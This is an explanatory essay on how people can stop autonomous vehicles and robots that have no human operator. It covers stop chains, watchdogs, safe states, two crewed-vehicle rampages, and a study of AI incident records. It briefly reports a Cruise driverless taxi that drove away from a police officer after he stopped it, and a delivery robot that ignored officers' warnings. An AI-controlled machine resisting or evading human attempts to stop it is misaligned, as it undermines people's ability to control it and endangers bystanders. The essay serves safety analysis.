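# Stopping a mobile AI-controlled machine that has no human operator

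## Mobile machines, their operators and the ways to switch them off

An autonomous machine is a vehicle, aircraft, boat or robot that chooses its own movements from moment to moment without a person steering. Driverless taxis and delivery robots already work in ordinary streets, often with a supervisor watching from an office. Like any machine that can hurt people, they need an off-switch, meaning any way for a person to reliably stop the machine when they choose. A button, a radio command or a steel gate can each be an off-switch. A car or tank with a driver has another that nobody had to design, because people can stop it by stopping the driver. An autonomous machine has no driver, and its remaining off-switches can fail at the same time.

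### A robot that keeps driving

In a hypothetical case, an electric delivery robot carries a meal along a pavement at 6 km/h. *Make Delivery Smart with Automated Delivery Robots*, a page from Japan's economy ministry (METI), gives this as the top speed the country allows small delivery robots on pedestrian paths. An onboard computer steers the robot, and a supervisor in an office across town watches it and three others by camera. Manila Bulletin's *Japan rolls out humble and lovable delivery robots* describes the same ratio at a Panasonic control centre. The supervisor's picture from this robot then goes blank while the robot keeps driving.

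Every commanded stop goes through a series of steps called the stop chain. Somebody must notice the danger, decide to stop the machine and send the command. Equipment on board must receive the command and act on the motors or brakes, and the machine must then come to rest.

The supervisor first has to notice that something is wrong. If her picture goes blank, she cannot tell whether the cause is a broken camera, a dead screen, a gap in mobile coverage or a crash. People on the pavement know even less, because nobody outside a vehicle can see that it has lost its connection, as *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out about remotely driven cars. Companies sometimes learn of a problem only after the event. When a Serve Robotics delivery robot smashed through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, the company said that its local team went to clean up "as soon as we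 learned about the incident", in a statement printed in CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*. The company did not say in the statement when it learned of the crash.

Next she has to decide whether to act, and since connections drop and come back all the time, it is natural to wait. People may fail to act even when the evidence is plain. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, recounts an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston. A man was caught at the foot of an escalator, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

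If a remote supervisor presses "stop", her console sends the command over the same mobile network that carries the robot's camera picture. If only the camera has failed, the command arrives. A robot's link is the radio or network connection between it and the people supervising it. If the robot has lost that link, the command doesn't reach it, and the onboard computer keeps driving the motors until the robot hits something solid or its battery runs down.

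Even a chain that works can be too slow. The distance a machine covers between the first sign of danger and standstill is roughly *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the total delay before the brakes engage and *a* its deceleration. If the supervisor takes fifteen seconds to notice, decide and press the button, a robot moving at 6 km/h travels 25 metres in that time. DoorDash's delivery robot Dot, built for streets and cycle lanes, runs at 32 km/h according to La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí! Un robot que hace delivery se metió en el medio de un allanamiento*, and would travel about 133 metres. Braking at 3 metres per second squared adds half a metre for the slow robot and 13 metres for the fast one, so nearly all of the distance comes from human delay. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, lists a bounded handover delay among the requirements for any human takeover.

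The six steps also reduce reliability. If each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 94% of the time.

On 18 May 2022, Cruise, the driverless-taxi subsidiary of General Motors, came close to having mobile machines with no human operator. It lost touch with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents reported in WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the riders or open the system for steering stopped cars to the roadside. The cars sat still, and Cruise told WIRED that it programs them to pull over and switch on their hazard lights when they meet a technical problem. Designers decide beforehand what a machine does when it loses its link. A car that kept travelling at 32 km/h for those 20 minutes would have covered nearly 11 kilometres.

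### What "no operator" can mean

An operator is a person whose continuing actions keep a machine doing what it does, whether aboard or at a distance. A gardener operates a hand-guided mower, because it stops when the gardener lets go of the handle, but the imagined robot's supervisor is not its operator, because it goes on delivering while she is at lunch. The European Union (2026) makes a similar distinction in its machinery regulation, using different terms. A "driver" is responsible for a machine's movement and may ride on it, walk beside it or guide it by remote control. A "supervisor" oversees an autonomous machine from a distance, without watching it constantly, and may order it only to start, stop or move to a safe position.

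People use the phrase "no operator" for three situations, and each needs a different remedy. Sometimes it means only that nobody is steering. On 15 June 2026, DoorDash's robot Dot drove into the scene of an armed police operation in Chandler, Arizona, and did not turn back despite officers' warnings. Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026) reports that the police found no operator on the spot and had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to remove the robot. DoorDash says that Dot "stopped and waited safely". Either way, a responsible company existed and answered, but the officers had no driver they could order to move.

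In other cases somebody supervises the machine but cannot be reached, or cannot reach it. Cruise's staff were in that position in May 2022. Cruise blamed "wireless connectivity issues" for a later stoppage that left as many as ten cars standing in San Francisco's North Beach, according to Autobody News' *Cruise Explains Driverless Robotaxi Traffic Fiasco in San Francisco*. The European Union's regulation requires that an autonomous machine be unable to operate while its supervisory function is inactive, so a robot built to that rule should not keep driving when its supervisor's screen goes blank.

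Control may also be split among several parties, none of which can stop the whole system. Perez finds that in agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement, the developer, the company that deploys the system and the firm that runs the infrastructure can each halt only a part. Control of the delivery robot could easily be split in the same way. A restaurant platform might assign its orders, a software firm supply the driving model, a network company carry its data and a local contractor charge its battery. The robot may keep moving even after the platform cancels the order and the network company closes the account.

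Perez also offers some evidence on what people usually lack when they want to stop an AI system. Two language models from different laboratories separately coded some 1,400 incidents from a public database, and 1,213 stayed in the analysis. In about 80 per cent of those, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle, cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked someone with clear authority to order it. When the harm was physical, as with vehicles and robots, the technical capacity to stop the system was mostly missing. The figures describe reported incidents coded by machine, so they are weak evidence of how often stops fail in general. They suggest starting with the means of stopping before considering permission.

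### Five routes to a stop

A person standing next to the machine can use a control on its body, usually an emergency stop. An emergency stop, which can also be remote, overrides all other functions and brings the machine to rest. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for these devices, "a single human action" must be enough to trigger the stop (quoted in Perez).

Someone further away can send a stop command by radio or over a mobile network. The command works only if every step of the stop chain works, including the steps that failed in the imagined case.

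The simplest device that lets a machine stop itself is a watchdog, a timer that stops the machine unless an "all is well" signal keeps arriving. The rescue robot in *Athena* (2026) has one in its remote emergency stop, which cuts the power if no message arrives for 300 milliseconds. At Dot's speed of 32 km/h, a machine would travel less than three metres in that time, compared with 133 metres during the fifteen-second human delay. Watchdogs can also monitor each other. *ZeloS* (Bohn, Siebenrock and colleagues, 2025) describes a 69-kilogram research vehicle whose central watchdog stops all the wheels if a wheel module reports an error or stops sending signals, while each wheel module stops on its own if commands from the centre cease. A more drastic version is self-termination, in which an onboard device separate from the main controller stops the machine if it breaks set limits. One such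 limit may be a geofence, a boundary on a map that the machine's own equipment should keep it from crossing.

When a machine has a driver, other people can try to stop it by shouting at the driver, ordering them to stop, arresting them or, in war, shooting them. The dead man's control also relies on a person, because it stops the machine as soon as that person lets go. The European Union's regulation requires a similar control for machines that a person guides on foot, which may move only while the driver keeps operating the control. Neither method works on an autonomous machine, because it has no driver.

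The remaining option is to use outside force or barriers, such as a gate, a ditch, a net or a heavier vehicle. Force does not depend on the machine's electronics, but somebody has to bring enough of it to the right place in time.

| Route | What it needs | An ordinary failure that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Control on the machine | A person within reach who recognises the control | Nobody nearby knows that the button exists |
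| Command over a link | An alert supervisor, a working connection and a receiver aboard | The mobile network drops out |
| The machine stopping itself | A sensor or timer that detects the fault, and brakes that the faulty part cannot override | The computer steers wrongly but keeps sending "all is well" |
| Acting on the driver | A driver, aboard or at remote controls | The owner replaces the driver with software |
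| Force or barriers from outside | Enough strength, at the right place, in time | The machine has passed before the equipment arrives |

Five routes offer less protection than they appear to if one event can disable several that were thought to be separate. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physical AI* describes a "fallback ladder" that prioritizes responses that do not rely on the failed components. For the supervisor with the blank screen, that means turning early to routes that do not use the network.

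A stop must also leave the machine in a safe state, the condition in which a stopped machine does least harm, such as parked, landed or lying down. Engineers call a machine fail-passive if it becomes harmless when it loses power or control. A slow wheeled robot on level ground is nearly fail-passive, but a humanoid robot falls over without power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore takes balanced standing as the humanoid's safe state.

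### Why mobility matters

The usual ways of stopping factory machines were developed for machines that stay in one place. A fixed robot arm works behind a fence and draws its power through a cable, and the people around it know where the switch is. According to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), cutting the power is a reasonable emergency stop for such arms but not for walking robots. Even a walking robot is much easier to make safe if it stays in one workplace. In the factory design of *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, the main protection comes from the layout of the workplace and a light curtain, a screen of light beams that triggers a stop when a person or the robot interrupts it, and the emergency stop is only a supplement. A robot that goes out into the street no longer has the protection of the layout or the curtain.

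A mobile machine carries its own energy supply, so it cannot be stopped by unplugging it. The European Union's regulation requires mobile machinery to have an easily accessible device for disconnecting the battery. This device is far more useful to a mechanic working on a parked machine than to a pedestrian near a moving one. The remaining charge or fuel determines how long the machine can keep running without help.

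A mobile machine also travels away from the people who know how it works, so those near it may not know how to stop it. The Chandler police told Dot to turn round, as they would have told a motorist. They had no training in its controls and no reason to have any. Bystanders may also mistake a pause for a shutdown. Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* describes videos of the Serve robot that hit a shelter in Chicago. It came to rest amid the broken glass, stood still for a few moments, backed up several feet and later drove off. Anyone who had walked up to it during the pause would have been next to a machine that was still switched on. A second company's robot hit another Chicago shelter the next day. Both companies sent staff to the scene afterwards, which is often the quickest way to get someone who understands the machine within reach of it.

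### Control aboard and control from a distance

Whether cutting the connection helps stop a machine that nobody can switch off depends on where the AI runs. If the AI runs on a distant server and sends its steering commands over a network, cutting the connection separates the machine from its controller. Perez writes that an AI agent's output turns into action only through an ordinary program that executes it, and that people can halt that program by revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection, "whatever the model produces". The machine may still roll on for a while, because a motor controller that holds the last speed it received will keep the wheels turning at that speed until a timer runs out or a new command arrives. The wheel modules of ZeloS have their own timeouts for such cases.

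If the AI runs aboard, cutting the wireless link disconnects the supervisor but leaves the controller running. In ZeloS, for example, the main onboard computer hosts all the driving software, and Wi-Fi connects it to an outside workstation where the user monitors the vehicle and sets up tests. Jamming the Wi-Fi would prevent the user from monitoring the vehicle and remove one way of ordering a stop, but the driving software would remain on board. As a second layer, Bohn and colleagues provide a switch on the vehicle and a certified wireless emergency stop. Either one removes the torque from the motors without going through the driving software.

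Many machines split the work between computers. For example, a distant server may set destinations while an onboard computer steers. It is hard to tell from outside how much each does. On 28 June 2022, a lost server connection disabled nearly 60 Cruise cars across San Francisco over 90 minutes, according to WIRED. The server may have been driving them, but Cruise said that cars stranded in the May outage "were able to move over" thanks to fallback systems. If that is right, an onboard system could still steer without the connection, and the cars stopped because Cruise had designed them to.

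A single remote server may control a whole fleet, and shutting it down leaves every machine without its controller at once. When each machine carries its own AI, people have to stop the machines one by one, unless they still have a link that reaches them all.

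## Stopping a tank by stopping its driver, and what changes without one

Police seldom have to stop a vehicle they cannot damage, but San Diego police did on the evening of 17 May 1995, when Shawn Nelson, a 35-year-old plumber who had served in a US Army tank battalion, stole an M60 tank from a National Guard armoury. Nobody challenged him when he drove in. He broke into three padlocked tanks, started the third and drove it over a chain-link fence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tank's Driver Beset by Drug, Money Problems*, he covered six miles in about 22 minutes, rammed at least 40 vehicles and tried to hit the police cars following him. His average speed was therefore only about 26 km/h, although Reeves (1995), in *San Diego tank 'joyrider' shot dead by police*, put the top speed at 64 km/h (40 mph).

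The police had no weapon that worked against a tank. Officers drove around it and tried to clear the road ahead while their commanders asked the National Guard for advice, but the Guard had little to offer. Assistant Chief George Saldamando described a tool called a tank breaker bar, which is pushed into a cog of the track. It works only if the tank is already standing still and someone has a bar at hand.

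The tank lost a tread and got stuck when Nelson tried to cross a freeway's concrete center divider into the oncoming lanes. Four officers climbed on top, opened the locked hatch with bolt cutters and ordered him to surrender and let go of the controls. When he refused, one of them shot him once in the upper right shoulder, killing him.

The tank had already stopped when the officer fired, but the men on top of it did not know that it was disabled. One of them, who had crewed tanks in the Marine reserves, believed that Nelson had changed gear for a spinning manoeuvre that frees a stuck tank. Saldamando said that Nelson was "still actively trying to break loose", and that the police would have been in serious trouble if Nelson had missed the divider. On this account, the divider stopped the tank and the shot kept it from moving again, though nobody knows whether it could have got free with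 only one tread.

The reports differ on several details. The Los Angeles Times gave 22 minutes and 53 tons, and Reeves gave 25 minutes and 57 tons. KGTV's local retrospective, *25th anniversary of destructive tank rampage*, gives 23 minutes and 60 tons, and adds that Nelson died later in hospital. The Seattle Times' *Tank's Hijacker Troubled* also gives 22 minutes, but its wording is so close to the Los Angeles Times' that it hardly counts as an independent source. Reeves wrote that no bystanders were hurt, whereas both American papers reported injuries to a mother and child whose van Nelson rammed. Only one difference bears on how the tank was stopped. The Los Angeles Times reported that the tank was still running when the officers climbed onto it, but Reeves wrote that Nelson was trying to restart the engine. If the engine had stalled, the tank was further from moving than the officers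 feared.

Two days after the theft, Governor Pete Wilson ordered the National Guard to develop a system to prevent anyone from stealing a tank again, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Wilson Orders a Theft-Prevention System for Tanks*. The Guard had already taken the batteries out of 28 training tanks, and it disabled its other tracked vehicles throughout California. Its commander promised that even a trained crewman would not be able to start one. All of these measures work only on a parked tank. The San Diego police separately took up the problem of stopping a tank already on the road when they reviewed their tactics.

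Wilson's order made sense for the danger he faced, because the trouble began when an unauthorized person climbed into the tank. A lock against thieves will not prevent an autonomous machine from going wrong after its owner has sent it out.

### The armoured bulldozer in Granby

Nine years later, police in Granby, Colorado, could not reach the driver of an armoured bulldozer. On 4 June 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a muffler shop owner angry about a zoning dispute, drove it through the town. *An intro*, a summary by the local paper, Sky-Hi News, describes layers of steel and concrete over a Komatsu D355A. According to Firehouse's *Colorado Fire Station Smashed Along With Several Buildings In Bulldozer Rampage* (2004), the concrete between the metal plates was 12 inches thick.

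Police bullets did little more than mark the plating, and a giant earthmover sent against the bulldozer could not stop it, according to CBS News' *Colorado's Weirdest Crime*. Undersheriff Glen Trainor jumped on top and tried to breach the hatch, according to Sky-Hi News' *Citizens reflect on June 4, 2004, bulldozer attack in Granby*. CBS News reports that the bulldozer hit 12 buildings and did $5 million in damage. It puts the length of the rampage at 90 minutes, while the local paper's summary puts it at two hours.

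The bulldozer ground to a halt in the wreckage of a warehouse, Banda (2004) reported for the Associated Press in *Armed man in bulldozer goes on rampage in Colorado town*. Reaching the driver took until early the next morning. The authorities first tried to blast their way into the cab. The Seattle Times' *Angry businessman 'levels' his complaint in armored bulldozer* (2004) reported at least one explosion but no clear sign that it had pierced the armour. A police SWAT team eventually cut through with a torch. Officers looked through a hole of about one square foot and saw Heemeyer's body with a gun beside it, the sheriff said in the Associated Press' *Rampage ends in Colorado town* (2004). He had apparently shot himself.

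In both towns, an obstacle that nobody had put there for that purpose stopped the machine. In San Diego, police opened the hatch with bolt cutters within moments of the crash, but opening the one in Granby took most of a night with explosives and a torch. Although Heemeyer was in the bulldozer the whole time, nobody outside could use him to stop it. A driver gives the police a way to stop a machine only if they can get to him or he listens to them.

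### The argument from the missing driver

These cases suggest an argument about machines that have no driver at all. It runs as follows.

1. People can stop a crewed machine by acting on the machine or by acting on its driver.
2. When the machine withstands them, the driver is the route that remains.
3. An autonomous machine has no driver.
4. Some failures put all of its other stops out of action.
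5. In those failures, the machine has no off-switch.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but some of them need more support than the tank and the bulldozer provide.

A tank can be stopped by acting on the machine, which includes blocking its path or letting it run out of fuel, or by acting on its driver. Shooting or seizing the driver requires a way in, but talking to him requires only that he can hear, and a radio or telephone makes that possible through any thickness of steel. A human driver may surrender, tire, lose his nerve or give in to someone he trusts. None of this worked on Nelson, whom the police repeatedly ordered to come out. Persuasion is too unreliable to be an off-switch in the strict sense, but it might work where weapons cannot. An autonomous machine does not tire or become frightened. It responds to a shouted order only if its designers have made it able to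 recognise one, and the police who shouted at the delivery robot Dot in Arizona could not tell whether it had recognised theirs.

The claim that a machine can still be stopped through its driver when the machine itself is hard to stop is less secure, because it assumes that stopping the driver also stops the machine. A vehicle may keep moving after its driver dies because of its momentum, a slope or the weight of a foot on the accelerator. If a tank lost its driver while moving at Nelson's average speed, and friction alone slowed it at half a metre per second squared, the stopping-distance formula shows that it would roll for about another 50 metres. From 64 km/h it would roll for about 320 metres. In either case it would go much further if the engine were still pulling, while a dead man's control would shorten the distance. The San Diego case does not settle whether stopping the driver would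 stop a moving tank, because the divider was already holding the tank when the officer fired. It is good evidence, though, that police can keep a stationary tank stationary by stopping its driver.

It also assumes that somebody can reach the driver in time. In San Diego, nobody could reach the driver during the 22 minutes before the crash, and in Granby nobody ever could. Neither of these crewed machines had an off-switch while it was moving, because nobody could count on stopping it. Removing the driver from such a machine removes a chance of stopping it that was already uncertain.

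How much the chance of stopping the driver improves safety depends on how well the machine protects him. In an invented example, all the other stops fail in 10 of every 10,000 emergencies. If the police can stop the driver in half of those cases, the crewed machine stays out of control in 5, and removing the driver raises that to 10. If the driver sits behind a foot of concrete and the police succeed only one time in ten, removing him raises the number from 9 to 10. An ordinary car or lorry has windows and doors, so removing its driver increases the risk more than it would for an armoured bulldozer.

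Nelson and Heemeyer were the danger in these two cases, but drivers can also prevent accidents. A driver who notices that the brakes feel soft can shift down and steer into a hedge, and nobody outside has to do anything. An autonomous machine has no driver for the police to stop, and it also lacks this kind of help unless its designers have built in a substitute. Without a driver, nobody aboard can go on a rampage, though a different kind of failure, such as a software fault or an intruder in the software, could still send the machine into a crowd.

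### The computer as a driver

If an autonomous machine's driving software runs on a computer aboard it, wrecking that computer ends the steering as surely as killing a driver does. This partly supports the objection that the computer is itself a driver, and that removing the human crew therefore makes the machine no harder to stop.

A computer is harder to find than a human driver. A driver needs a seat, controls within reach, some view of the road and a way in and out, so an officer can tell roughly where he is, and the builder has to provide an opening. A computer needs electricity, cooling and data from its sensors, all of which can reach it through cables and ducts. It can sit under the floor or behind the battery, in a sealed case with no hatch above it, and a stranger can't tell where it is by looking at the machine. The builder may also have fitted a second computer that takes over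 when the first one fails, because a car that loses its only computer on a motorway is dangerous. Destroying one computer may therefore not stop the machine. A machine converted from a crewed vehicle may be easier to stop, since it may still have a hatch to get in by and levers to use inside.

A machine may also keep rolling after its computer is destroyed. Wrecking ZeloS's main computer should bring it to rest because its wheel modules have timeouts, but a machine whose motor controllers hold their last speed could drive straight ahead, unsteered. A designer can decide in advance what the machine will do, and so can make destroying its computer a more dependable way to stop it than killing a driver whose foot is on the accelerator.

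Another point in the objection's favour is that destroying a computer needs less justification than killing a person. The San Diego police had to justify killing the driver by the danger to everyone else on the road. Destroying a computer harms nobody by itself, so officers who have the means could act much earlier, on weaker evidence and with less to lose if they are wrong. Whether they have the means depends mostly on what force they can bring against the machine from outside.

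Unlike the tank in San Diego, an autonomous machine therefore has nobody aboard whom others can order, persuade or threaten, and nobody sitting in a known place behind a door. But people can sometimes reach and destroy its controller. When they can, the machine still has an off-switch, and the argument does not apply to it.

### When every other stop fails

The argument depends most on the premise that some failures disable all the other stops at once. This is easily confused with the much weaker claim that every stop can fail, which does not imply that they all fail in the same event. For example, each of a house's four doors may sometimes jam without all four ever being jammed on the same day. In symbols, with *r* for a stopping route and *m* for a failure, the weak claim is ∀*r* ∃*m* (*m* disables *r*), and the argument requires ∃*m* ∀*r* (*m* disables *r*).

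Examples of single failures support only the weak claim. The strong claim requires at least one example in which every method of stopping the machine fails together. For example, a machine the size of a car could be driving along an empty road at 30 km/h, faster than most people can run, so nobody can reach the button on its side. A software fault has corrupted its steering but not the part that reports to the watchdog, so the watchdog doesn't stop it. The same fault has filled the radio unit's memory, which prevents the supervisor's command from getting through. The nearest vehicle heavy enough to block the road is twenty minutes away. The fault has disabled two of the stopping methods, and the machine's speed and the distance to the nearest heavy vehicle have ruled out the others.

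Designers know about such events and can make them less likely by keeping the radio receiver and the brakes separate from the driving computer. Only an analysis of the particular machine can show how often they would still happen. The argument requires only that such an event be possible, as it plainly is for a machine without independent stops. For a machine with several well-separated stops, the premise may be true only of events so rare that they matter little.

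If the premise holds, then during some failures no person can reliably stop the machine when they choose to. This is a much weaker claim than that the machine is unstoppable. Nelson's tank stopped at a freeway divider and Heemeyer's bulldozer stopped in a ruined warehouse, although nobody had been able to choose when. An autonomous machine can hit a wall, lose a wheel or run out of charge, and a failed link can recover while the machine is still moving. "No off-switch" describes a period when people have to wait for such an event. The harm depends on how long that period lasts and what is in the machine's path. At Nelson's average speed, a machine travels about 440 metres every minute.

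### What recorded incidents can add

The two rampages involved human drivers, so they cannot show whether AI systems cause harm that people have no means of stopping. Perez's analysis of 1,213 incidents from the public AI Incident Database offers more direct evidence. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, but none of the 1,213 fell into the category for incidents in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

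That zero is consistent with the view that "unstoppable" is the wrong word, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Perez counted a stop as possible if somebody could have built the technology for it, whether or not anybody had, and very little is impossible by that standard. For a person standing in front of a moving machine, a brake that could have been fitted but wasn't is equivalent to having no off-switch.

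In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a means of stopping it was possible but absent, and Perez recorded the missing element as legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among physical harms and among agentic systems, which here include self-driving vehicles and patrolling robots, technology was missing more often than legal authority.

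| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent (Perez) | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 8% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 10% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 17% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 80% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 13% |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 42% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 86% |

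Each of the 632 incidents is classified by both type of harm and type of system, so an incident in which a robot hurt somebody can count among both the 64 cases of physical harm and the 35 cases involving agentic systems.

This supports the argument less strongly than it first seems to, because many of the cases did not involve machines that move by themselves. Of the 51 technical gaps in cases of physical harm, fewer than half involved vehicles (15) or robots (nine). Another 18 involved chatbots and other conversational systems, which had contributed to self-harm or given bad medical advice, and the remaining nine were a mixture that included navigation apps and missile-defence systems. The agentic group is more relevant, because 15 of its 30 technical gaps involved vehicles and eight involved robots.

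A bigger difficulty is what Perez means by a "technical gap". One of Perez's examples is the Tesla that drove under a white lorry in 2016 while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on, killing the man at the wheel. The cameras did not distinguish the lorry from the bright sky. The missing technology was real-time hazard detection, and the car had brakes and a driver who could have used them. In another example, from the same year, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall hit a small child, causing a scrape and some bruising, and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. Perez again identifies the gap as missing hazard detection. Both machines failed at the first step of the stop chain, which is detecting the danger. The argument depends on whether a person who had noticed the danger in time could have stopped the machine, and neither case shows this.

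The coding is uncertain. The two language models that did the first coding, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in about 60 per cent of incidents. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez decided the disputed cases that involved agentic systems or physical harm, so the rows of the table that matter most here depend heavily on one reader's judgment. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five. No agreement figure exists for the split between legal and technical gaps. Perez had not planned the breakdown by harm and autonomy in advance and calls it exploratory. There are only 35 agentic cases, so moving a few from one column to the other would change the percentage noticeably, though 13 would have to move to turn the technical majority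 into a minority.

The database also leaves out most successful stops. If someone presses a button and a robot halts a metre from a child, usually nobody is hurt, so nobody files a report.

Even the incidents counted as stops seldom involved a person halting a moving machine. Of the 241 stops, 209 were withdrawals by companies, orders from agencies or courts, or cut-offs by service providers. The other 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system in real time. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 as a stop, although it came after one of the cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Perez does not count the mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of the collision, because the harm was already complete. The distinction is hard to see, since in both cases the harm was done before anybody intervened.

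Agentic systems were stopped in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic ones. Perez cannot say whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because the systems are more dangerous. Since institutions made so many of the stops, people at the scene may still have had no way to stop the system themselves. For example, a regulator can ground a fleet the week after a crash even if no one could stop the car that crashed.

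Only two of the 1,213 incidents are in Perez's category for systems that resist being stopped. One involved a chatbot, and the other a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco that pulled away from a police officer in 2022 after he had stopped it. The taxi is the closest case in the data to an officer trying to order a driver out of a vehicle that has none. Yet Perez's coding lists a technical cut-off as having stopped the car, so it could still be stopped by other means without a driver.

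## Choosing the state in which the machine should come to rest

Cutting the power is a safe way to stop a machine only if the machine is harmless without power, or "fail-passive", as a slow delivery robot on level ground nearly is. A drone falls when its motors lose power, a boat drifts with the current, and a two-legged robot may topple onto someone nearby. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each machine before they build its off-switch, because that choice determines which parts must still work during a stop. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposed method for keeping AI systems within safety rules, cites a similar idea in the European Union's AI Act, which requires a stop procedure that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state".

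### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. In a Category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately and nothing controls how the machine comes to rest. In a Category 1 stop, the motors keep their power while the machine brakes and lose it once the machine has stopped. In a Category 2 stop, the motors keep their power both while the machine brakes and after it has stopped.

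The four-legged robot Spot has close equivalents of Categories 0 and 1. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* documentation describes one command that cuts motor power immediately and another that makes the robot try to stop and sit down before cutting the power. In *Robot Services*, the company warns that an abrupt cut makes Spot drop and encourages programmers to use the gentler command where possible. Agility Robotics' two-legged warehouse robot Digit 5 provides an example of Category 2. It can stand still to let somebody pass, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, but it must keep its motors running to stay upright.

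Category 0 is not always the shortest stop. A wheeled robot that loses power at 6 km/h and coasts, slowing by 0.2 metres per second every second, rolls about seven metres, compared with half a metre if it brakes. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* for a four-legged robot advises users to allow up to about a metre for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes.

Besides requiring that a single human action trigger an emergency stop, ISO 13850 forbids the machine to restart by itself when somebody releases the button. The emergency stop also "shall not be applied as a substitute for safeguarding measures" (quoted in *ARC-2*), so a manufacturer cannot leave off a guard because the machine has an emergency stop. *Stop Categories*, an article on machinery safety, notes that an emergency stop must not be Category 2. According to Schneider Electric's summary of the rules, designers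 choose the category by assessing the risks of the particular machine.

The ban on Category 2 makes sense for most machines, because a machine that still has power can start moving again, as the delivery robot in the Chicago bus shelter did after its pause. The ban causes problems for a machine that is safe only while its power is on.

### Safe states for different machines

SAE J3016, which defines the terms of automated driving, calls a vehicle's safe state its "minimal risk condition". According to *ARC-2*, choosing one means considering the risks of both stopping and continuing. The same comparison applies to machines that fly, float or carry things. A power loss and a computer failure can have different effects, because the motors may keep running after the computer fails.

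| Machine | Safe state | What it needs to get there | If the power fails | If only the computer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Standing with its brakes on, out of people's way | Brakes that hold without power | Stops on level ground, may roll on a slope | May continue at its last speed |
| Car in a live lane | Parked away from traffic | Steering, brakes, sensors and room at the roadside | Coasts to a halt in the lane | May drive on unsteered |
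| Multicopter | Landed on clear ground | Motors, balance control and enough charge to descend | Falls | Loses its balance and falls |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Landed on a runway or open field | Airspeed, working control surfaces and a place to land | Glides, unguided if the control surfaces have no separate battery | Flies on unguided until it hits something |
| Boat in a current | Moored or anchored, clear of other boats | An engine to reach the mooring, or an anchor that reaches the bottom | Drifts | May motor on in a fixed direction |
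| Robot holding a load | Load on the ground, arm at rest | Power to lower the load, or a brake and gripper that hold without it | Drops the load unless brake and gripper hold | May keep holding the load or swing it |

For a wheeled robot, the choice mostly concerns the brakes. An unpowered robot whose wheels turn freely would go from rest to nearly 18 km/h in ten seconds on a 5 per cent slope, ignoring friction. Designers can prevent this with a brake that a spring closes and an electric current holds open, so a power failure applies it.

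In traffic, a brake that engages automatically can leave a car stationary in the path of faster vehicles. Driverless taxis have sometimes stopped in such positions. Reaching the roadside takes longer, and the steering and brakes must keep working throughout the move. A car that averages 60 km/h during a ten-second move to the hard shoulder travels about 170 metres.

A multicopter, a drone held up by several rotors, needs its motors running until it touches the ground. If they fail at a height of 50 metres, it hits the ground about 3.2 seconds later at roughly 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. If it was flying forward at 36 km/h, it hits the ground about 32 metres further on. Its ordinary stop command should therefore be "land". Cutting the motors makes sense only when a fall would do less harm than further flight, for example when a drone above an empty field is heading for a crowd.

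A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stand still in the air, because its wings produce lift only while it moves. Circling can give people time to decide, but it uses up fuel or charge. If the engine stops at a height of 100 metres, an aircraft that glides ten metres forward for every metre it sinks can reach landing places up to a kilometre away. It needs working control surfaces to steer to one, so they need a battery that does not fail with the engine.

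A boat drifts when its engine is switched off. A current of one metre per second carries it 3.6 kilometres an hour, which may be harmless on open water but not upstream of a weir. A boat can also hold its position by running its engine against the current. It then looks stopped from the bank, but it stays still only while the engine, steering and position sensor all work.

A robot arm that holds something up may sink when it loses power, so *Stop Categories* recommends a mechanical brake or similar device for vertical movements. Whether the gripper should hold on or let go is a separate decision. An electromagnet drops a steel plate as soon as the current stops, whereas a spring-closed gripper keeps holding it. But if the gripper has closed on somebody's hand, holding on is dangerous, and rescuers need a way to open it without power.

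### The fail-passive gap

Two-legged robots pose the same problem near people. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the newspaper that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Makers said they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid.

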